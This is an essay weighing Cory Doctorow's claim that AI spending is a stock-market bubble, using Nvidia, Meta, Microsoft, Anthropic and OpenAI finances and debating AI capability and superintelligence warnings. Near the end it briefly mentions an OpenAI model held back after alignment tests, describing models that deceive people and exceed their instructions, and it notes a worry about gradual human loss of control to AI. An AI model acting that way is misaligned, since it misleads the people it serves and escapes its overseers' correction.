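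Meta also plans to raise cash by selling a new class of non-voting shares, which would protect Zuckerberg's control. This plan comes closer than any of the companies' other recent decisions to Doctorow's description of a firm that creates shares to pay for growth.

### Nvidia and the DeepSeek sell-off

Nvidia sells the chips that the other three companies are buying, so its growth does not depend on persuading anyone that AI will eventually be profitable. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% in a year, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Its net profit was $65.3 billion. If Doctorow is right about Nvidia's customers, the company is making real profits that will not last.

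His main example of the danger is the 17% fall in Nvidia's shares on January 27, 2025. A week earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones and had apparently cost far less to train, and investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Doctorow's book overstates the loss as "two! thirds! of! one! trillion! dollars!" ($667 billion).

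Doctorow warns that a fast-growing company may never recover once its growth stalls. Nvidia's shares, however, regained about half of their loss the next day and reached a new record by June. Its sales of data-centre chips kept growing, so the investors who sold had misjudged demand this time.

In a longer fall that began in October 2026, Nvidia lost $2.6 trillion of market value in seven weeks, according to Dina (2026), in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*. Doubts about AI spending contributed, but so did the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an early-stage inquiry by the US securities regulator into the company's accounting. When the board rehired Huang on November 23, the shares rose 31% in a day, a gain that Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, put at about $1 trillion.

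Just before that jump, investors valued Nvidia at roughly $3 trillion. That was 12 times its annualized profit from the latest quarter, and no more than about 16 times its profit over the previous four quarters. Target, Doctorow's example of a mature company, had a P/E of 13.34. Nvidia's sales had doubled in a year, yet its P/E was close to Target's, which suggests that many investors already expected its profits to fall. Doctorow's account of overpriced growth stocks doesn't describe that situation well. If there is a bubble at Nvidia, it is more in the profits, which depend on other companies' spending, than in the price investors pay for them.

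### The $100 billion IOU

In *Bubbles are REALLY evil* (Pluralistic, May 2026), Doctorow accuses the big AI companies of passing "the same $100b IOU around really quickly" and pretending it is in all their bank accounts at once. The sum matches a plan Nvidia and OpenAI announced in September 2025. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI built data centres using ten gigawatts of Nvidia's equipment.

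Huang had estimated that each gigawatt would cost $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. For the first gigawatt, Nvidia would pay OpenAI $10 billion for shares. OpenAI, or a cloud company building on its behalf, would then buy the $35 billion of equipment, returning the $10 billion to Nvidia as sales. Nvidia would record $35 billion of revenue, about $26 billion of it gross profit at its usual margin.

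But the other $25 billion for the equipment would have to come from elsewhere, so less than a third of the sale would be circular. The money for buildings and power would also have to come from elsewhere. The companies did not complete the plan in that form, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead. Its data-centre business now takes in more than three times that amount every quarter.

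Doctorow also calls the practice fraudulent and compares it with WorldCom, which he says faked orders for optical fibre. WorldCom's main fraud was to record everyday costs as investments, which inflated its profits. Nvidia announced its investment publicly. The better precedent is from the late 1990s, when telecoms manufacturers, including Nortel, lent customers money to buy their equipment. When the customers failed, the manufacturers lost both the loans and the future sales.

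Nvidia's exposure to this depends on its customers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) shows that $60.1 billion of the quarter's data-centre revenue came from hyperscale customers, the operators of the largest data centres. Microsoft and Google have large profits to spend. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses, and had almost tripled in a year. Some of those cloud companies rely on borrowed money and on investment from Nvidia, so Doctorow's worry is most reasonable for the fastest-growing part of Nvidia's business.

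### Whether investors reward the spending

If companies spend on AI to support their share prices, investors should generally welcome higher spending. The table gives some of the best-known reactions.

| Results | Company | Spending news | Shares afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Alphabet | $75 billion for 2025, well above forecasts | Down 7% |
| July 2025 | Meta | Low end of 2025 range raised to $66 billion | Up 11% |
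| October 2025 | Meta | Much larger increase promised for 2026 | Down 11% |
| October 2025 | Alphabet | 2025 plan raised to at least $91 billion | Up 2.5% |
| January 2026 | Microsoft | Record $37.5 billion in a quarter | Down 10% |
| January 2026 | Meta | $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026 | Up 10% |
| October 2026 | Meta | Low end of 2026 range raised to $135 billion | Up 5% |
| October 2026 | Alphabet | Record $51.4 billion in a quarter | Down |
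| October 2026 | Microsoft | $45.2 billion, below its own forecast | Up about 3% |

In the eight cases where spending rose or hit a record, the shares went up four times and down four times. Companies announce their spending along with their results, so no single reaction isolates the effect of spending. The most useful comparison is between two of Meta's announcements. In October 2025 it promised a big increase in spending for 2026, and its shares fell 11%. Three months later it put a number on that increase and its shares rose 10%, but it also forecast its fastest revenue growth since 2021. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent less than the $50 billion it had forecast. Its shares rose after that report in October 2026, but investors were not rewarding a decision to cut spending. Azure had beaten expectations, and Microsoft blamed late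 deliveries for the lower spending.

Investors seem to reward growth that has already begun and to tolerate the spending that comes with it. Doctorow could answer that a company that dropped out of AI would do even worse. Apple is a problem for that answer. Its markets are saturated and it spends a small fraction of what the others do on data centres. Yet it was worth over a trillion dollars more than Nvidia even after Nvidia's rebound, according to *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket* (Mawson, 2026).

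Doctorow (2026) suggests another reason for the spending in *Free lunches*, published on November 24. He argues that monopoly profits let Big Tech waste hundreds of billions of dollars on share buybacks and on data centres that can never make money, without getting into serious trouble. Jensen made a similar argument in 1986 about oil companies, which had more cash than good investments and kept drilling anyway. Doctorow's argument explains better than the growth-stock account why companies spend in ways that investors dislike. It also fits poorly with that account, because managers who can safely waste money have less to fear from the stock market.

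### $50 billion against $1 trillion

In an interview released in September 2026, Doctorow said that the AI sector takes in about $50 billion a year. "Easy to make $50 billion a year if you start with a trillion," he added. He did not explain the $50 billion figure, which is almost certainly too low. Microsoft's $37 billion was already three quarters of it in April. Azure and Google Cloud together brought in about $26 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, or more than $100 billion at a yearly rate. Not all of that increase came from AI, and some of it came from AI labs spending their investors' money, but it covers only two companies and one year's growth.

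The comparison also sets one year's revenue against spending on equipment that lasts several years. Technology companies say data-centre hardware lasts five years. Doctorow says it lasts two or three, and calls the difference "accounting fraud", though he names no company. If the whole trillion went on hardware, it would cost $200 billion a year over five years, or $400 billion a year over two and a half, before electricity and staff. AI revenue of $100 billion a year would cover between a quarter and a half of that. Doctorow is probably right that the industry as a whole has not earned back its spending, but his ratio of twenty to one greatly exaggerates the gap.

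### Whether a crash would remove 35% of the market

Doctorow says that seven AI companies make up 35% of the S&P 500, and that when the bubble bursts it will "vaporize (at least) 35% of the US stock market". He doesn't name them, but the number fits the Magnificent Seven: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Their collapse alone would wipe out 35% of the index's value only if all seven became worthless.

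In September Doctorow said that six of the seven "are losing ungodly amounts of money". But Microsoft made a net profit of $36.6 billion in the quarter that ended that month. Nearly three quarters of Alphabet's operating profit came from outside its cloud business, mostly from advertising. These companies may be losing money on AI, but people would still buy iPhones and advertisers would still pay for search ads if AI shares crashed.

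Doctorow's theory implies a loss smaller than 35%. If all seven companies lost two thirds of their value, as he expects Amazon to do when it stops growing, the index would fall by about 23%. For the index to fall by 35%, its other companies would have to lose almost a fifth of their value as well. That could easily happen in a recession, and the S&P 500 fell by about half after the dot-com bubble, so a 35% fall is plausible even though the reasoning behind it is wrong.

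Doctorow writes in his book, as quoted by Kilian, that the crash will "put 2008 in the shade" and match or exceed the pandemic sell-off. The S&P 500 fell by 57% between October 2007 and March 2009, and by 34% in early 2020. A 35% fall would be about as large as the pandemic sell-off and much smaller than the 2007–2009 decline.

Nvidia lost nearly half of its value in the autumn of 2026, which partly tested Doctorow's explanation. AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026) reports that the fall in technology shares pushed the S&P 500 into a correction, which usually means a drop of at least 10% from its peak.

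## What the explanation shows about AI itself and about warnings of superintelligence

Investors can bid up a company like Nvidia without believing in AI. In *AI solipsists and AI cynics*, Doctorow (2026) asked why some of the world's richest people had put more than $1.4 trillion into a story he finds implausible. Part of his answer is that many billionaires barely believe other people are real, so they find it easy to imagine a world without workers. He also thinks many investors don't believe in AI themselves but expect other people to.

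### Betting on what other people will believe

In 1936, the economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice, so a reader who wants to win ignores their own taste and guesses what the others will choose, while the others do the same.

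Doctorow's cynical investor makes two such guesses: whether a salesman can convince employers that AI will do their workers' jobs, and whether other investors will pay more for AI shares as employers sign up. The cynic then has to sell before the employers want their money back. Doctorow told Salon that these investors only have to get out before ordinary investors do. An ordinary investor may be someone with a pension in an index fund, which has to buy a large new company's shares once the company enters the index.

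Suppose a share costs $100 and an investor thinks it is really worth $40. She expects it to reach $150 in a year if other people still believe the story, and to fall to $40 if they don't. To earn an expected 9%, she needs about a 63% chance that they will still believe it, and her own opinion of AI affects only the $40 figure in this calculation.

Professional investors have behaved this way before. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel, in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), found that hedge funds held large amounts of technology stock during the dot-com boom and cut their holdings of many of those shares before prices fell. But the argument fits traders better than the companies building AI, because a hedge fund can sell its Microsoft shares in an afternoon, while Microsoft cannot sell its data centres just before a crash.

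Doctorow says employers believe the salesman because they hate dealing with skilled workers who tell them that their plans are illegal, stupid or impossible. He pictures the boss in the back seat with a toy steering wheel, hoping that AI will connect it to the car. He also says in Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026) that people in finance love a technology that lets money replace expertise, because the people with money usually lack the expertise. This may be true of some bosses, but he offers little evidence for it, and the wish to save on wages would explain the same purchases. We could tell the two motives apart if AI saved no money, because only a boss who wanted obedience would keep paying for it.

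### Motive and truth

Even if Doctorow's explanation is right, it shows that technology companies have a reason to promote AI whether or not it works, not that AI doesn't work. This is Michelle Pellon's main objection in a January 2026 essay. She argues that whether AI investment is a bubble and whether AI systems can do useful things are separate questions that need different evidence.

Pellon's best examples are old bubbles. Britain's Parliament approved more than 9,000 miles of railway during the mania of the 1840s, and hundreds of companies failed after 1847, but the trains worked. Amazon's shares fell by 95% in the dot-com crash, but American online sales grew from $27.6 billion in 2000 to $1.1 trillion in 2023. She also lists failures, including cold fusion and nuclear-powered aircraft, so she doesn't claim that a bubble shows a technology is good. She suggests checking whether the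 technology worked before investors funded it heavily and whether people with no stake in it could confirm the results.

Pellon is a little unfair when she says Doctorow concludes that AI's abilities are "largely illusory". He told Salon that AI is a fruitful way to make plug-ins, and he objects mainly to treating it as something extraordinary. He makes the narrower claim that AI cannot do the jobs its promoters say it will take over. The security writer Daniel Miessler thinks even this is badly wrong. In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk* (2025), he praises the idea of the reverse centaur but predicts that most jobs will disappear permanently, and says Doctorow is giving people harmful advice by telling them the boom will pass. Miessler offers little evidence for his forecast.

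*Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (Doctorow, 2026), published in June 2026, comes closest to a reply. It treats worrying about whether AI can do your job as unproductive. The same month, in *The (real) dead economy theory*, Doctorow (2026) argued that the danger to a worker is a salesman who persuades the boss to buy a chatbot that can't do the job. That is a reasonable thing to tell someone about to be fired, but his forecast of a crash depends on whether AI can do the job, the question he wants people to stop asking. If it can, employers will keep paying for it, and at least some of the promised profits will arrive.

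### Whether AI can do the job

Doctorow's evidence includes companies that regretted replacing staff with chatbots and, according to Ethics Unwrapped, an MIT study which found that 95% of commercial AI deployments fail. The 95% in that study, published in summer 2025, includes organisations that never ran a trial. About 20% of organisations had tested a specialised AI tool and 5% had put one into regular use, so roughly one trial in four succeeded.

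Doctorow also makes an argument about how the technology works. Older chess programs contained a model of the board and the rules. A language model has only statistical relationships between moves, he told Jacobin in October 2026, so it sometimes puts a piece on a square where it already has one. He calls such systems "theory-free".

The argument does not establish a clear limit on what language models can achieve, although they did make illegal chess moves. Pellon notes that the best score on a test made from real software faults rose from 1.7% in October 2023 to between 40% and 49% in December 2024. By late 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finished software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

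Mathematics is even harder to reconcile with a "word-guessing program". In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), though mathematicians dispute who deserves the credit. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog that month. Software has checked these proofs step by step. Even if the models were only guessing words, that was enough to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

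Proofs suit AI unusually well, though, because a computer can reject every wrong attempt. Much programming is similar, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. There is no quick check for a radiologist's report, and a missed tumour may not show up for years. Pellon cites an experiment with 758 management consultants, who worked 25% faster and produced 40% better work with AI on tasks that suited it, but did worse with it on a task beyond its abilities. They couldn't easily tell which kind of task they had. The experiment dates from 2023, and the models have improved enormously since. Doctorow's claim is out of date as a general statement about AI and skilled work, but his warning still applies most where mistakes are hard to see.

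### Whether AI companies lose money on every use

Doctorow's financial case starts with unit economics, meaning whether a company gains or loses money on each additional customer or use. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, Doctorow (2026) says that AI companies lose money on every new customer and every new use, and lose more with each generation of models. He adds that when these companies say they are profitable, they are using their own definition of profit, which breaks standard accounting rules.

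Six weeks later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts before listing on the stock market. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. The second quarter had revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of $974 million, which leaves revenue of $4.7 billion and a loss of about $1.7 billion for the first. Between the two quarters, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and costs by $4.2 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about 61 cents of extra cost, including the cost of developing new models. That is very hard to reconcile with the idea that every use loses money.

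In the third quarter, revenue reached $17 billion, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company still made money on an adjusted basis, with a margin of 15%, down from 19%. Doctorow's complaint about special definitions applies to the adjusted figures, which leave out pay in shares, but not to the second quarter's operating profit, which follows standard accounting rules.

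Standard accounting rules can also make a company's finances look worse than they are. Under these rules, Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, mainly because notes that investors could convert into shares rose in value as the company did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash flow for the same six months at positive $3.9 billion.

OpenAI looks much more like the company Doctorow describes. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts its operating loss at $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which makes OpenAI's about $10 billion. If the loss is for the same quarter, OpenAI spent roughly $2.35 for every dollar it took in. Much of that may have gone to developing new models,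 so OpenAI could still be making money on each use, but a loss this large gives little reason for optimism.

### Customers who can leave

Doctorow's other financial argument is that customers can move from one chatbot to another at almost no cost, so a company that builds a better model benefits from its lead only until a rival overtakes it. This would hold even if every use of AI made money. At a trade show, he asked makers of AI gadgets what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices, and they all said they could switch with a click.

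Events in autumn 2026 bear him out on this. 虎嗅网 reports that soon after its release in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had 5.9% of customers' spending on running AI models in their own software, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. Price cuts and discounts cut Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, though that is under 4% of what it earned. In *China has all but caught up*, Gary Marcus, another prominent AI sceptic, expects price wars to leave little profit for anyone, because Chinese companies now give away models close to the best American ones. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said Anthropic must embed itself so deeply in its customers' work that leaving becomes almost impossible.

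So far, few of Anthropic's customers seem to want to leave. By September 2026, the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, and some 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million in twelve months. This shows that many customers bought more after a year, but it doesn't prove that AI pays off for the final user, because some of these customers are probably software companies that resell AI and rely on investors' money themselves.

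Easy switching is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can't do the job. Customers who leave for a better model must be getting results they can compare. An industry can make a useful product and still earn very little profit, as airlines have for much of their history.

### Companies with no monopoly to protect

According to Doctorow, Google needed a growth story because it had already won the search market. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so neither had a saturated market or a high share price to defend. But Microsoft financed OpenAI, and Google and Amazon financed Anthropic, so his explanation applies to the two newer companies indirectly, through their investors' need for growth.

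The new companies now depend on growth even more than their backers do. Anthropic raised $81 billion on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and by December 4 its shares were 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The company is therefore worth about $2.2 trillion, or $32 for each dollar of annualized third-quarter revenue. When Doctorow compared Amazon with Target, Amazon was worth about $3.50 per dollar of sales. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that its annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recover that kind of outlay.

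OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. The company had already cut its fundraising goal from $30 billion to $20 billion and was struggling to raise even that. When news of the flat revenue came out, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12% in a day. Investors reacted to the stalled growth as Doctorow would expect, but OpenAI had not run out of possible customers, some of whom preferred its rivals.

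### Other reasons to spend so much

Companies might also spend heavily on AI because demand exceeds what they can supply, because they fear falling behind a competitor, or because their leaders believe it will transform the world. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same company, but they predict different behaviour.

If demand for AI is real, computing power should be scarce, and customers should keep buying when prices cover the full cost. Anthropic has rented computing power at short notice and at high prices, which is good evidence of scarcity, since a company that only wanted to look busy would have no reason to pay extra. The evidence on prices is weaker, because OpenAI still spends far more than its customers pay it.

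A company that spends because it fears its rivals will keep spending when the returns disappoint, but would gladly spend less if everyone else did too. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it planned at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI helps to build its own successors, and that it won't slow down alone. Doctorow is inconsistent about this motive. In Kilian's article for The Tyee, Doctorow treats the race between companies and nations as a marketing story that helps to bring in investment, but by September 2026 he was describing a real and ruinous race. The race could be both, but if it is real, companies have a reason to spend that has little to do with their share prices.

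People who sincerely believe their warnings of superintelligence should make choices that cost them money. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, recalls being slow to take Anthropic seriously as a business because it seemed more cautious and less commercial than OpenAI. A company planning a stock swindle would be unlikely to start that way. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. This structure protects a mission from shareholders, but it would protect the founders' power just as well.

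A better test will come when Anthropic's insiders are free to sell their shares. Doctorow's cynics should sell as much as they can, while believers should keep far more than a financial adviser would recommend. A long period in which investors rewarded cuts to AI spending would test the older companies. Managers who were spending to support the share price would cut back, while those who feared a rival or believed in the technology would keep spending.

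### A ban on superintelligence as a truce

In September 2026 Doctorow extended his argument to warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that the companies are in a race none of them can win, because customers will always leave for the next model. In his account, they would like to agree to stop competing, but that would be illegal, and Chinese developers would overtake them with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the companies persuade the government that superintelligence threatens humanity, however, he argues that the government will have to let them stop competing and ban the Chinese models. He points out that technology giants have colluded before, for example by secretly promising not to hire one another's engineers.

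A ban could help the companies it restrains. After the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, tobacco companies no longer had to pay for commercials that had mostly won smokers from one another, but smoking was still deadly. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to read the rule carefully, but it isn't evidence of whether the danger is real.

The plan would also be a poor one for the AI companies. If they couldn't build better models, their products would become more alike, and customers, who can switch with a click, would choose the cheapest. Anthropic would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power. Most importantly, investors who pay $32 for a dollar of revenue are paying for growth, and a ban would forbid the most spectacular part of the growth story. By Doctorow's own theory of share prices, AI companies should dread a ban.

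The companies have not united behind a ban either. The best-known call for one, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), came from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, but not the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) reported that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, about a hundred people protested outside its offices against its race to build more powerful models. Doctorow's *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* (2026) counts Meta among the companies in the race, yet Mark Zuckerberg has complained that AI developers' talk is "so filled with doom". Platformer observes that Zuckerberg's own proposals, such as building data centres faster, also suit his company.

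Doctorow has a better argument about fundraising. He told Salon that when critics call AI an extraordinary danger, they help Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic persuade Gulf investors to fund them instead of, say, rebuilding a gas terminal. Anthropic's prospectus supports only part of this. It does present AI as extraordinary, saying that it may soon "dramatically" speed up the company's own research. But Mowshowitz found that it plays down the danger and mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly, which is some evidence against the idea that warnings of doom attract investors.

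Some warnings have cost money. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its makers intend. The previous model, GPT-6, had helped to lift OpenAI's revenue by nearly 50% in a quarter, so having no new model until mid-November was probably expensive. Doctorow could fairly answer that a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is simply a bad product, but that behavior is also close to what people warning about AI fear.

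Doctorow dismisses superintelligence itself because he thinks a word-guessing program will never become conscious, however much computing power it gets. In his 2026 book he writes that "no horse is going to foal a locomotive". But a system doesn't have to be conscious to pursue a goal or do damage. One reviewer from the AI safety movement made this objection and noted that corporations, whose power Doctorow has spent much of his career criticising, may not be conscious either.

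The same reviewer thought that people worried about AI catastrophe should take Doctorow's argument about labour seriously. Some researchers expect humans to lose control gradually, as institutions hand decisions over to AI one by one. The use of reverse centaurs, who approve a machine's work too quickly to check it and lose their own skills, could be an early stage of that. Doctorow's book cites a Polish study of colonoscopies, in which the share of unassisted examinations where doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics adopted AI. The reviewer hoped that both camps might support stricter regulation, though Doctorow told Salon that he sees no need for a moratorium.
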